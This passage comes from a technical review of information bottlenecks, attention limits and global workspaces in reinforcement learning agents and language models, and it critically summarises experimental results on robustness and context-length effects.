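The agent with ten patches kept at least 94% of its score in every test. The others lost much more when the colours changed or the bars appeared. However, the blob barely affected PPO or the evolved agent, so agents could ignore it without the patch limit.

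In DoomTakeCover, the changes were higher walls, a different floor texture and a block of text near the top of the screen. The agent with ten patches scored 934, 1,120 and 1,035, while the world model fell from 959 to between 218 and 243. The world model also compresses its input heavily, but it learns to do so to reconstruct images rather than to play the game. Tang and colleagues suggest that it therefore keeps visual details that don't matter for the task, and that its output misleads the controller when those details change. A tight limit can make an agent more fragile if training leads it to keep such details.

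The agent with ten patches failed three other tests. When Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake lane. When they replaced the grass with YouTube videos, the agent stopped the car while its patches were on a cat. When they replaced the grass with random noise, all ten patches were on the noise and the score fell to −58.

Training a new agent in the noisy version helped, though its patches still never landed on the road. It averaged 452 points with 5 patches, 577 with 10 and 660 with 20, so the tightest limit gave the lowest score. The vote had worked in the original game because the background was plain and the important things stood out. In the noisy version, the background was more eye-catching than the road and took every patch, so having fewer patches only gave the controller less information. The single cue in the earlier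 constructed example had the same weakness, because the agent kept whatever had been most useful in training.

These tests also can't isolate the effect of the limit, because the agents differed in many other ways. The agent with ten patches had far fewer parameters, and its controller received the patches' positions but not their contents. Withholding the contents may account for much of its robustness, since a new grass colour can affect the controller only by changing which patches win the vote. Tang and colleagues varied the number of patches only in the noise test. They acknowledge that their changes suited attention-based methods. They didn't change the appearance of the important objects, and expect that their agent might do as badly as others, or worse, if that changed. Each row of the table describes one trained agent over 100 episodes, so the table doesn't show how much the results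 would vary between training runs.

### Turning a charge into a training loss

The limit of ten patches is the same in every frame, whereas a penalty on mutual information allows an agent to let through more information at difficult moments and less at easy ones. Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for a neural network that takes in images, so researchers train on a substitute.

The agent's policy has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the observation *s* and produces a probability distribution *p*(*z* | *s*) over a code *z*, which is a short list of numbers. The agent draws a code at random, and the decoder chooses the action from the code alone. For each number in the code, the encoder usually sets the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve. A wide curve makes the number noisier, which hides information about the observation.

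The information that the code carries is

*I*(*S*; *Z*) = E[KL(*p*(*z* | *s*) ‖ *p*(*z*))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The term *p*(*z*) is the distribution of codes averaged over everything the agent observes, which is the part nobody can compute. Designers replace it with a fixed distribution *q*(*z*), called the prior, which is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The result is

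E[KL(*p*(*z* | *s*) ‖ *q*(*z*))] = *I*(*S*; *Z*) + KL(*p*(*z*) ‖ *q*(*z*))

The last term is never negative, so the substitute can overstate the information but never understate it. Training then maximises

E[reward] − λ E[KL(*p*(*z* | *s*) ‖ *q*(*z*))]

where λ is the charge per nat. A large λ makes information expensive. Most of the papers write β for this quantity, but it works the opposite way from the β in the formula for limited agents above, where a large value made information cheap.

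For one number in the code, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. If the encoder produces μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every observation, the penalty is zero and the code carries no information. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.82 nats, and with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 it is 3.8. The penalty therefore rises as codes move away from zero and as they become more precise. Training will preserve a distinction between two observations only if the distinction increases reward by more than it increases the penalty.

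### Comparison with ordinary regularisation

Engineers already have simple ways to discourage overfitting, known as regularisation. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. A bottleneck is worth the extra complication only if it does something these methods don't.

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) first compared networks with an information bottleneck to networks with other methods on a classification task. Each training example contained two patterns, either of which was enough to identify the right answer, but only one kind of pattern appeared in the test data. Every network fitted the training data perfectly, so the test error measured how much each had relied on the pattern missing from the test data. With few training examples,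 networks with a bottleneck had lower test error than the others, which mostly performed alike.

In that task, the lasting pattern was also the more general one, since it came in fewer variants and each variant applied to more examples. A penalty on information favours compact codes, so it plausibly favours a pattern like this. It would not help in this way if the lasting pattern were the more complicated one. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that compression doesn't guarantee robustness when conditions shift, but they think it is reasonable to assume that it helps in most environments, because underlying regularities such as the laws of physics usually stay the same.

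Noise in an agent's code can also harm its training data, because the agent generates that data by acting. The noise can make it take a bad action and end an episode before it reaches anything worth learning from. Igl and colleagues therefore switched the noise off while the agent collected experience and estimated how good a situation was. They then updated the policy with an even mix of two versions, one with the noise and one without.

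The experiments used Multiroom, a grid world with one to three rooms in a row, where the agent has to find and open doors to reach a goal. Every episode has a new random layout, so an agent can't succeed by memorising layouts. With the bottleneck and the selective use of noise, agents solved 43% of layouts with two rooms and 21% of those with three. Fully trained agents without a bottleneck, including ones with dropout or weight decay, solved fewer than 3% with two rooms and none with three. These figures are averages over 30 training runs. The test used the same mix of layouts as training, so the results show better learning but provide little evidence of robustness to distribution shift.

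The other test was CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels and then faced new ones at the highest difficulty. All of them already used weight decay and data augmentation, which distorts the training images so that the network can't rely on exact pixels. Adding either dropout or batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, made the agents worse on the new levels. Adding the bottleneck with selective noise made them better. Igl and colleagues report these results as curves from three training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

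A CoinRun test without weight decay or data augmentation had a different result. Agents with the bottleneck learned faster, but their scores on new levels fell as training went on, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Igl and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck doesn't prevent overfitting by itself. They conjecture that it helps an agent find general features early on, when it has seen little of the game, and that other regularisation methods have to stop the agent from memorising levels later.

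The noise itself seems to help. When Igl and colleagues updated the policy using only the version without noise, their method became equivalent to a simple penalty on large values in the code, and the agents did worse in CoinRun than those trained with the even mix of noisy and noise-free versions.

### Raising the charge

A penalty on the information an agent's encoder passes on has no effect if it is too small and prevents learning if it is too large. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that a high penalty from the start of training outweighs the reward before the agent has learned anything useful. They therefore began with no penalty and raised it gradually, so that the encoder learned what mattered before it learned to discard the rest. This also gave them a series of policies at different penalties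 to test in turn.

Their clearest result comes from CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. They trained agents with poles 0.45 to 0.55 units long and pushes of strength 7 to 13. Without a bottleneck, the agent failed on pole lengths that were not in its training. With a well-chosen bottleneck penalty, it handled almost every combination of lengths from 0.1 to 1.7 and pushes from 1 to 40. It also scored above 195 out of 200 with poles up to 6.8 units long and pushes of 80 and 160.

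The agent could handle more of the 20 unfamiliar combinations as the charge increased from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, but the number fell sharply at higher charges. Lu and colleagues' appendix contradicts this peak by putting the best policy at a charge of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They saw the same rise and sharp fall in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forwards.

A sharp fall in reward is unsurprising in a task where mistakes add up. As the penalty on information rises, the codes for different observations overlap more, and the agent pushes the wrong way more often. Suppose, as an exaggeration, that a single wrong push drops the pole. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time would then get through 200 steps in 82% of episodes, compared with 13% for an agent that is right 99% of the time. A small loss of information at each step can therefore remove most of the reward.

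The gains were smaller in harder tasks. Lu and colleagues trained the HalfCheetah robot with a body density of 750 to 1,000 and tested it from 50 to 2,000. Performance fell outside the training range with or without a bottleneck, but the agent with a bottleneck did better at most densities, especially low ones. In a simulation of a humanoid robot with altered body mass and joint damping, the best penalty on information use raised the average reward in unfamiliar conditions by about 30%. That figure probably overstates what a designer could expect in practice, because the best penalty was chosen using results from the unfamiliar conditions, which a designer would not know in advance.

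In their conclusion, Lu and colleagues claim an advantage over weight decay and dropout as well, but they report no results for either. The tests by Igl and colleagues are much better evidence for that comparison. Lu and colleagues also warn that a noisy encoder may occasionally produce an extreme code and a badly wrong action. A good average score in new conditions does not show whether this happens, and such errors could matter a great deal on a real robot.

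Robustness to deliberate attacks can follow the same curve. *Drop-Bottleneck* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced a bottleneck that learns a separate probability of deleting each input feature, with a penalty for the features it keeps. The paper tested it on an image classifier rather than an agent. The attacks made small changes to the pixels of correctly classified images to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer.

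| Charge | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.5% |
| 0.003 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 18.5% |
| 0.03 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 85.5% |

At a penalty of about 0.3, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was close to zero. The standard bottleneck, which uses Gaussian distributions, did not protect against this type of attack at any penalty.

Passing on fewer features did not by itself protect a classifier from attacks. With a penalty of 0.01, a version of the bottleneck without randomness kept 8 of 1,024 features, and 20% of attacks succeeded. Kim and colleagues also chose 8 features by a simpler method, ranking each one by how much information it gave about the answer, and 99.5% of attacks on that classifier succeeded. Both classifiers used 8 features, but in the first, the network that produced the features had trained with the limit and could adapt to it.

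Kim and colleagues used the same bottleneck to help agents explore mazes. Agents that rarely receive a reward often get a bonus for seeing something new, but a source of random images, such as a television that keeps changing channel, can then attract them forever. Kim and colleagues computed the bonus from compressed observations so that random images would look less new. In the hardest version of one maze, with three kinds of visual noise, their agents averaged 0.90, 1.00 and 0.90 out of 1. A leading earlier method averaged 0.19, 0.79 and 0.50, and the same system with the standard bottleneck averaged 0.37, 0.70 and 0.67. The policy still received the full noisy image, so limiting only the signal that guided exploration was enough to keep the noise from ruining training.

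### Charging for information in the action

A code can carry information that never affects what the agent does. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*, put the charge on the action instead. Their Capacity-Limited Actor-Critic subtracts λ *I*(*S*; *A*) from the reward and computes the information as a difference between two entropies (entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is):

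*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*)

*H*(*A*) is the spread of the agent's actions over all situations, and *H*(*A* | *S*) is the average spread within one situation. The agent calculates *H*(*A*) from running estimates of the mean and variance of its actions.

The capacity-limited method differs by one term from Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that rewards agents for keeping their actions random. Soft Actor-Critic in effect penalizes an agent for departing from a policy that chooses all actions equally often, while the capacity-limited method penalizes it for departing from its own usual mix of actions. An agent that always does the same thing therefore gets a large penalty under Soft Actor-Critic but none under the capacity-limited method. When the penalty is very high, the capacity-limited agent may act at random in every situation or repeat one action in all of them,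 since neither behavior uses any information about the situation.

Malloy and colleagues first tested the algorithm in a chain of five states. To move along the chain, the agent had to choose a number between 0 and 1 that was close to a hidden target for its current state. They drew new targets from the same distribution every 50,000 steps. Right after each change, the capacity-limited agent did worse than the others, but it improved quickly and overtook them. It had learned which numbers were likely to work across targets and started its search there. They designed this environment to bring out the difference between the algorithms, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't establish how often it will.

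Malloy and colleagues then trained agents to control a simulated four-legged walker and a double pendulum. After training, they changed physical properties such as friction, mass and gravity, by up to about 5% in one test and by 5 to 10% in another. The capacity-limited agents largely kept their performance, while Soft Actor-Critic's fell considerably, especially with the walker. The researchers chose the penalty on the unaltered task and kept it for the altered ones, which makes this a fairer test than picking the best penalty afterwards. However, the changes were much smaller than those in CartPole. The researchers also published the results only as graphs and didn't compare the penalty with dropout or weight decay.

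An information penalty that works well for one task can't be carried over to another. The best values in these studies ranged from 10⁻⁶ in Multiroom to 2 for the double pendulum. This is partly because the agent weighs the penalty against its reward, so doubling all the rewards in a game halves the effect of the same penalty. Malloy and colleagues derive a version in which the designer sets a target number of bits and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to meet it, although their experiments used fixed penalties.

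Unlike an image classifier, an agent influences what it will see next, which gives it another way to use less information. In *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), the agent can use what it has already seen to avoid relying on later observations, and it can steer towards situations in which good decisions take few bits. A driver penalised for using information might prefer a clear, straight road to a crowded short cut, because the next few seconds on the clear road are easy to predict. Eysenbach and colleagues report up to five times as much reward as with a standard bottleneck, and more robust policies that generalise better to new tasks. The fivefold figure compares two limited agents, so it doesn't measure a gain over an agent with no limit.

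### Deciding whether to look

An ordinary bottleneck doesn't reduce how much information an agent gathers, because the encoder reads the whole input before compressing it. The encoder can also fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020) avoid both problems with an agent that decides whether to look at part of its input without first seeing that part.

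The method divides the input into a standard part, which the agent always gets, and a privileged part, which may be difficult or slow to obtain. In a maze, the standard part might be the few squares in front of the agent, and the privileged part might be the direction of the goal or the output of a slow planning program. A small network reads the standard part and produces a number *d* between 0 and 1. With probability *d*, the agent reads the privileged part in full. Otherwise it uses a random code from the prior instead, and no part of the system reads the privileged part. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty on the information that the code carries about the privileged part, given the standard part.

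Goyal and colleagues trained agents in small mazes and tested them in larger ones. In one set of mazes, the training mazes had two small rooms and the test mazes had six or twelve larger ones. In the other set, the agent had to find an object among nine connected rooms, which were bigger in the tests than in training. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached its goal within 500 steps.

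| How the agent uses the goal's location | 6 rooms | 12 rooms | Object, bigger rooms | Object, biggest rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides first whether to look | 82% | 60% | 64% | 52% |
| Always looks, then compresses | 72% | 55% | 46% | 22% |
| Always looks, with no limit | 66% | 49% | 40% | 24% |
| Can look as one of its actions, for a small penalty | 57% | 43% | 39% | 16% |
| Looks at random times | 60% | 41% | 38% | 12% |

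The agent with no limit had the most information but did worse than the one that chose when to look. Good's argument doesn't apply to these agents, because they had to learn how to use the goal's location, and they learned this in small mazes. A policy that responds to the goal's location at every step has many chances to pick up habits that only work in small mazes.

Seeing less was not enough by itself to improve performance. The agent that looked at random times also saw less than the unlimited one, and it did worse in all four tests. Letting the agent choose when to look was not enough either. When looking was another action with a small penalty, the agent did worse than one that always looked, probably because it had to learn the value of looking by trial and error in mazes that gave a reward only at the end.

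The agent used the privileged input at sensible times. When that input came from a planner, 72% of the agent's calls to it came near junctions and 28% in hallways, where there is usually only one way to go. Goyal and colleagues found that the agent consulted the goal in about 20% of cases in a navigation task and the planner in about 15%, which saves considerable computation when each call runs a demanding program. The method's mathematics relies on the standard and privileged inputs being independent. This is rarely true of a maze and the route through it, but Goyal and colleagues report that violating the assumption did no visible harm.

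They also treated messages from other agents as the privileged input. Groups of agents had to move to particular landmarks, and each agent had information that others needed. Groups that always exchanged messages ended up an average of 4.85 units from their landmarks with six agents and 5.44 with ten. Agents that decided when to consult the others ended up slightly closer, at 4.72 and 5.22, while using the messages only 23% and 34% of the time. Agents that consulted the others at random half the time ended up farthest away, at 4.95 and 5.65.

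## Passing information through a small shared workspace

The parts of a single agent have to exchange information. Designers who want to limit this exchange often borrow from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, but only a little information can be available to all of them at once. The processes therefore compete to put information into a small shared store, the workspace, and whatever gets in reaches all the others.

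In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) interpret attention as the policy that admits only useful information to the workspace. They interpret working memory as the ability to hold and manipulate information there.

### The engineering case

A designer can use a workspace without accepting any claim about consciousness. One practical reason to use one is that only a few items can get through, so training has to favour those that matter for the task, and the receiving parts can't come to depend on details that never reach them.

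Another reason for a small shared workspace is to coordinate the parts of a system. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driving. One part of the system tracks the car's position in its lane, another adjusts the steering, and others watch for danger. If a child is in the street, a warning has to reach every part at once, in a form they can all use, and override what they would normally do.

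A workspace also saves computation. If 100 parts each send a message to every other part, they send 9,900 messages. With a workspace of 8 places, each part needs 8 comparisons to write and 8 to read, or 1,600 comparisons in all.

A large shared workspace could also coordinate an agent's parts by sending the same warning to all of them. An agent that improves when it gets a small workspace may have gained from the sharing rather than the size limit. An experiment has to vary the workspace's size, as well as add or remove it, to separate these two effects.

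### From modules to broadcast

In Goyal and colleagues' design, the parts are called modules and the places in the workspace are called slots. Both hold lists of numbers. Each round of communication has four steps:

1. Each module updates its own state from its input.
2. Each slot computes a query from its current contents, and each module computes a key and a value from its state. Comparing keys with queries gives attention weights, as in the agent that chose ten patches. The new material for slot *j* is Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ*v*ₖ, where *v*ₖ is the value from module *k* and *w*ⱼₖ is its weight.
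3. A learned gate mixes the new material with the slot's old contents, so a slot can keep something for many rounds.
4. In the broadcast, every module compares a query of its own with all the slots and adds a weighted mix of their contents to its state.

The modules compete in the second step, because a slot's weights add up to 1. If four modules have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, they get 81%, 11%, 4% and 4% of the slot. Under this soft competition, the low-scoring modules still contribute a little. Under hard competition, the network keeps only the highest scores and sets the other weights to zero. If it keeps two, the same modules get 88%, 12%, 0% and 0%.

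The number of slots limits the amount of information only loosely. A slot of 16 ordinary 32-bit numbers could in principle hold 512 bits, far more than most decisions need. The information penalties described in the last section limit the number of bits directly, whereas a small workspace mainly limits how many separate things the modules can conveniently share.

### Varying the number of slots

Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots in a network that predicts the motion of bouncing balls. They compared these versions with one in which the modules communicated in pairs. The table shows each version's prediction error and how well it kept the balls apart in its internal representation (1 is perfect).

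| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (communication in pairs) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Networks with two workspace slots did worse than those with no workspace, networks with five did best, and networks with ten did barely better than those that communicated in pairs. Goyal and colleagues take the decline at larger sizes as support for limiting the channel. This decline is their most direct evidence for a limit, because the networks with five and ten slots both had a workspace. But the evidence comes from one prediction task, in which the network took no actions, and the sharp drop between eight and ten slots has no obvious explanation.

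The gain was much smaller in a harder test, in which the network had to track an object in a video even when other objects covered it. A standard network with pairwise communication located the object correctly 70.8% of the time. The networks with a workspace scored 71.3% with soft competition and 71.1% with hard competition. Goyal and colleagues count this as confirmation, but the differences are about the size of the variation they report for the standard network (0.44 points).

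They also tested agents that play Atari video games. Each agent had ten modules and trained on one of three games, then on one of twelve others. Over the 36 combinations of games, agents with a workspace scored a median of 13% higher on the first game and 11% higher on the second than agents whose modules communicated in pairs. This suggests that a workspace helps an agent learn a new game without losing its skill at the old one. The experiment doesn't measure robustness to an unexpected change, since the agents trained on both games, and it doesn't separate the effect of the workspace's small size from the effect of sharing it.

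Another experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that memory accounts for part of the benefit. They trained a network to answer questions about coloured shapes in an image. When they cleared the workspace at every layer, so it couldn't carry anything forward, the network learned much more slowly. The workspace stayed the same size, so its limited size can't explain the difference.

### Planning with a few objects

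The best evidence that a small channel makes an agent more robust comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent crosses a grid of 8 × 8 cells to reach a goal, and the episode ends without reward if it steps into lava. Its network represents the grid as 64 objects, one for each cell. Before it acts, the agent simulates up to five moves with a learned model of their effects.

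The limit applies to this model. For each move the agent considers, an attention step selects a few of the 64 objects. For a step forward, for example, it might select the agent's own cell and the one ahead. The model predicts how the selected objects will change and whether the move will earn a reward or end the episode, then copies the changes back into the full picture of the grid. Zhao and colleagues compared this planner with one that had no such limit but was otherwise as similar as they could make it.

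Every episode had a new random layout. In training, the agent started on the left or right edge and had to reach the opposite side, and each eligible cell in between had a 35% chance of containing lava. In the tests, the agent travelled between the top and bottom edges without further training, and the lava probability ranged from 25% to 55%.

The two planners did not differ significantly in layouts like those used for training. In the rotated layouts, the planner with the limit did clearly better over 20 training runs. With lava at 35%, Zhao and colleagues also tried selections of 2, 4, 8 and 16 objects. Selections of 4 and 8 worked best, but all four sizes beat the planner without a limit. In this task, then, the limit made the agent more robust to one kind of distribution shift without measurably hurting its performance under normal conditions.

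The limited planner may have an advantage because each move depends on very few cells. A model that predicts all 64 cells from all 64 can learn chance relationships between distant cells that don't hold in a new layout. The advantage persisted when Zhao and colleagues gave every cell a random, changing colour, and when the agent had to fetch a key before opening a chest. In the second task, the model had to select the key to predict what would happen at the chest.

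The part of the agent that estimated how promising each situation was had no such limit, and it did not transfer well. In the rotated layouts, the agent did better when it explored simulated moves at random than when it followed those estimates.

Unlike the other planner, the limited planner also trained to infer each move from the selected objects before and after it. This extra training improved its results in the rotated layouts, especially when the selection was small, so it may account for part of the limited planner's advantage. Zhao and colleagues also tested only grid worlds, where selection is unusually easy because the world is already divided into objects. An agent with a camera would first have to learn what counts as an object.

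### Two designs compared at the same memory size

*Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent embodied in a realistic multimodal environment* (Dossa and colleagues, 2024) tests a workspace with more realistic images and sounds. The agent moves through 3D scans of real buildings to find an object making a noise, such as a dripping sink or a crackling fireplace. The noise may stop before the agent arrives, so the agent has to combine what it heard with what it sees. It learned by imitating a program that could already reach the object.

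One network processes the images and another the sound. The workspace is a single list of numbers, which also serves as the agent's working memory. At each step, attention weights determine how much of the current image, the current sound and the old contents go into the updated list. The agent uses the workspace's contents to choose its action, and both networks receive those contents at the next step. The baseline agent has the same two networks and a standard recurrent memory, but no attention step and no feedback from the memory to the networks.

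Dossa and colleagues tested both designs over a range of memory sizes, with five training runs for each. The workspace agent reached the object in about 80% of episodes at every size except 256, where some runs did badly. The baseline was less reliable at small sizes and caught up as its memory grew.

Each comparison is between two designs with the same memory size, so it shows that the workspace design copes better with a small memory, not that shrinking an agent's memory improves it. The workspace agent did about equally well with small and large memories, while the baseline did worse with small ones. Dossa and colleagues conclude that the task needs little short-term memory and is therefore a poor test of memory capacity. They call the workspace agent more robust, meaning that it performed consistently across memory sizes. They didn't test it with noise or other disturbances.

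With a small workspace, the agent kept changing its mix of sight and sound during an episode, while with a large one it mostly settled on a fixed pattern at the start. This difference had little effect on success. The workspace did not hold on to information, although the theory predicts that it would. While the noise lasted, a separate classifier could tell from the memory what kind of object the agent was looking for, but its accuracy dropped abruptly in both designs once the noise stopped.

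### Removing slots and adding noise

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built an agent with a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers. The agent sees two cues in a small grid world, a colour and a type of object. It then moves around for a while and has to report each cue when it gets a signal. Phua trained the agent to imitate a program that knew the answers, then removed slots without training it further.

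| Slots left | Both reports correct |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 28.1% |
| 0 | 0% |

These are averages over 20 training runs. They show that the agent depended on its workspace, but they are weak evidence about how many slots an agent needs. Phua had arranged for the cues to reach the agent only through the workspace, so an agent with no slots had no way to know the answers. Two slots could still hold two cues, but the agent had learned to read four slots and had no chance to adapt. An agent trained with two slots from the start might have done much better.

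The experiment also didn't test competition, which is central to the theory and to the case for selection. In Phua's agent, a fixed rule puts each new item in the first empty slot and overwrites the first slot when all are full. The rule ignores how important an item is, so an important cue in the first slot is overwritten first. When Phua showed distracting items after a cue, the agent with four slots kept a trace of the cue through four distractors, but the agent with two slots had lost it by the second. A learned write rule might have kept the distractors out, as the attention step in Goyal and colleagues' design can.

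Phua's other main finding is that a small amount of noise inside the agent greatly reduces its accuracy. He added random noise to the slots after the agent had written to them and before it read them. When the noise was about 4% of the size of the normal signal, accuracy at the moment of reporting fell from 100% to 75%. With 10% noise, accuracy was close to chance. Training with dropout and weight decay didn't help, and neither did training with noise in the workspace.

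Phua calls this broadcast amplification, because the workspace passes noise on to everything that reads from it. However, he measured how much accuracy fell, not whether the noise grew. He also added the noise to the only route from the cues to the agent's actions, and he didn't compare this agent with one that received the same cues by several routes. The result still shows a danger of relying on a single channel, since an error there affects every part of the agent that reads from it.

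A second agent withstood the noise much better, keeping more than 80% accuracy even with noise at 50% of the signal. It had an additional module, a self-model, which reads a summary of the workspace along with the agent's other memory and its intended action, and estimates whether the action will be right. The agent stayed robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let the actions depend directly on the workspace, so the self-model can't have been filtering out the noise while the agent was in use.

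Compression alone doesn't explain the robustness either. In a test with only five training runs, Phua replaced the self-model with a learned network that compressed the workspace's contents into 64 numbers. This agent was as fragile as the original one. The remaining explanation is some other difference in how the agent with the self-model was built or trained. For example, it was also trained to predict whether its own reports would be correct, which may have changed what it stored in the workspace. None of the controls tested this separately, so the results don't establish Phua's broader suggestion that a workspace spreads information while a self-model controls its quality.

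The self-model clearly helped the agent judge how confident to be. In a separate task, removing it lowered accuracy only from 88.5% to 88.2%, but the agent then reported nearly the same confidence whether it was right or wrong.

Resistance to noise didn't carry over to other disturbances. Phua scored his agents on how widely they shared information and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Agents with higher scores tended to lose more accuracy when the task conditions changed. However, the agents with a self-model, which had by far the best-matched confidence, also best withstood noise in the workspace.

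### Workspaces inside language models

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has something like a shared channel. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to, and attention moves information between tokens. But Dossa and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 review by Patrick Butlin and others, argue that this isn't a global workspace. An ordinary transformer has no separate store that gathers information from specialised modules and sends it back to them, and information flows only forwards within a single pass.

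Designers can add a small shared workspace to a model. Goyal and colleagues divided the middle layers of a language model into four modules and let them communicate through two shared slots. The model predicted text better than a version whose modules communicated in pairs, and it did best when only two modules could write to the slots at a time. Both versions were divided into modules, so the test doesn't show that either would beat an ordinary language model.

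Training might also produce a workspace that nobody designed. A model could learn to use a small part of its internal state to hold information that many later computations need. Researchers could test for this by altering that part and checking whether many different abilities change together.

Even if there were clear evidence of a small channel in an ordinary transformer, it would differ from a limit that a designer imposes. In a design with slots, the modules can exchange information only through them, whatever the input. In an ordinary transformer, the other routes stay open, so the model could use the small channel for some tasks and bypass it for others, or stop using it after further training. There is also no setting that makes the channel larger or smaller, so nobody can train two otherwise identical models with different channel sizes and compare them. Deleting the channel would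 show that the model relies on it, as removing all of Phua's slots did, but not that the model benefits from the channel being small.

The context is also a kind of shared store, because information that can't flow backwards within one pass can return through the text the model writes. But unlike in a workspace, new text doesn't have to displace anything until the context is full.

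## How a crowded context changes a language model's decisions

Everything an agent reads and does adds text to its context, and much of that text is irrelevant to the next decision. Irrelevant text often harms a language model's decisions, though by Good's argument it shouldn't harm an ideal reasoner's. The context may be too long, it may contain misleading material, the useful part may be poorly positioned, or the model may have too many tasks at once. These problems usually occur together, so the most informative experiments change one and hold the others fixed.

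### Attention dilution

Suppose the attention score of one relevant token exceeds the scores of *n* irrelevant tokens by a margin Δ. From the earlier formula for attention weights, the relevant token's share is

share = 1 / (1 + *n* e^(−Δ))

| Irrelevant tokens | Share with a margin of 6 | Share with a margin of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 62% |

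When the context grows tenfold, the relevant token's score margin over the other tokens must increase by ln 10, or about 2.3, to keep its share of attention the same. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a standard model can't keep increasing this margin indefinitely. Its finite vocabulary limits how far apart its scores can be, so every token's share must eventually shrink towards zero as the context grows.

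The proof doesn't establish how soon this happens. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores within each attention head (the part of a layer that computes one set of weights) on about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in the larger Gemma 7B. One head in Gemma 7B reached 32.7, enough to keep nearly all of its attention on a single token among a million others.

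Designers can also offset dilution by multiplying the scores by *s* ln *n*, where *s* is a constant. The share then becomes 1 / (1 + *n*^(1 − *s*Δ)), which stays at a half or more at any context length if *s*Δ is at least 1. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical justification for this kind of scaling, which the Qwen models use. In the paper's simplified model, too little scaling makes all tokens become alike, and too much stops them from exchanging information. A single scaling factor may not suit a whole model, since *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that different heads need different amounts of scaling.

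In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of documents and name the one that best answers a question. The model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000 (about a million tokens). In the layer where the model selects its answer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1%.

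Scaling the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy on the largest collection to about 17%. The relevant document still received only 1.9% of the attention in that layer, so a small share can be enough. The accuracy of a conventional search system built from the same model fell from 95.5% to 20.2% over the same range, because larger collections contain more documents that look relevant but aren't. Much of the loss therefore came from the task getting harder rather than from dilution. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% in this test, and the harder task may explain much of that drop too.

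### Length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of context length. They took short problems that models usually solve and put filler between the question and the information needed to answer it. To check that the models could still find that information, they separately asked the models to recite it word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

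The researchers then blocked the models from attending to the filler, so they could attend only to the tokens of the original short problem. The only difference from the original was the distance between the information and the question.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
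| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Coding | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because the model gave no attention to irrelevant tokens. Du and colleagues attribute them to a bias in how positions are distributed in training. Blocking the filler may have caused some of the loss, since it created an input unlike anything in training. Llama lost 50 points on coding when the filler was blocked, but only 19.4 when the filler was blank spaces it could attend to.

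Even when the information was moved next to the question, with 30,000 blank tokens in front of both, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens between information and question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, 3.1 on coding and 1.0 on multiple choice. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 on multiple choice and gained 6.2 on maths. The published figures for a Claude model are hard to trust because two different tasks have identical results at every length.

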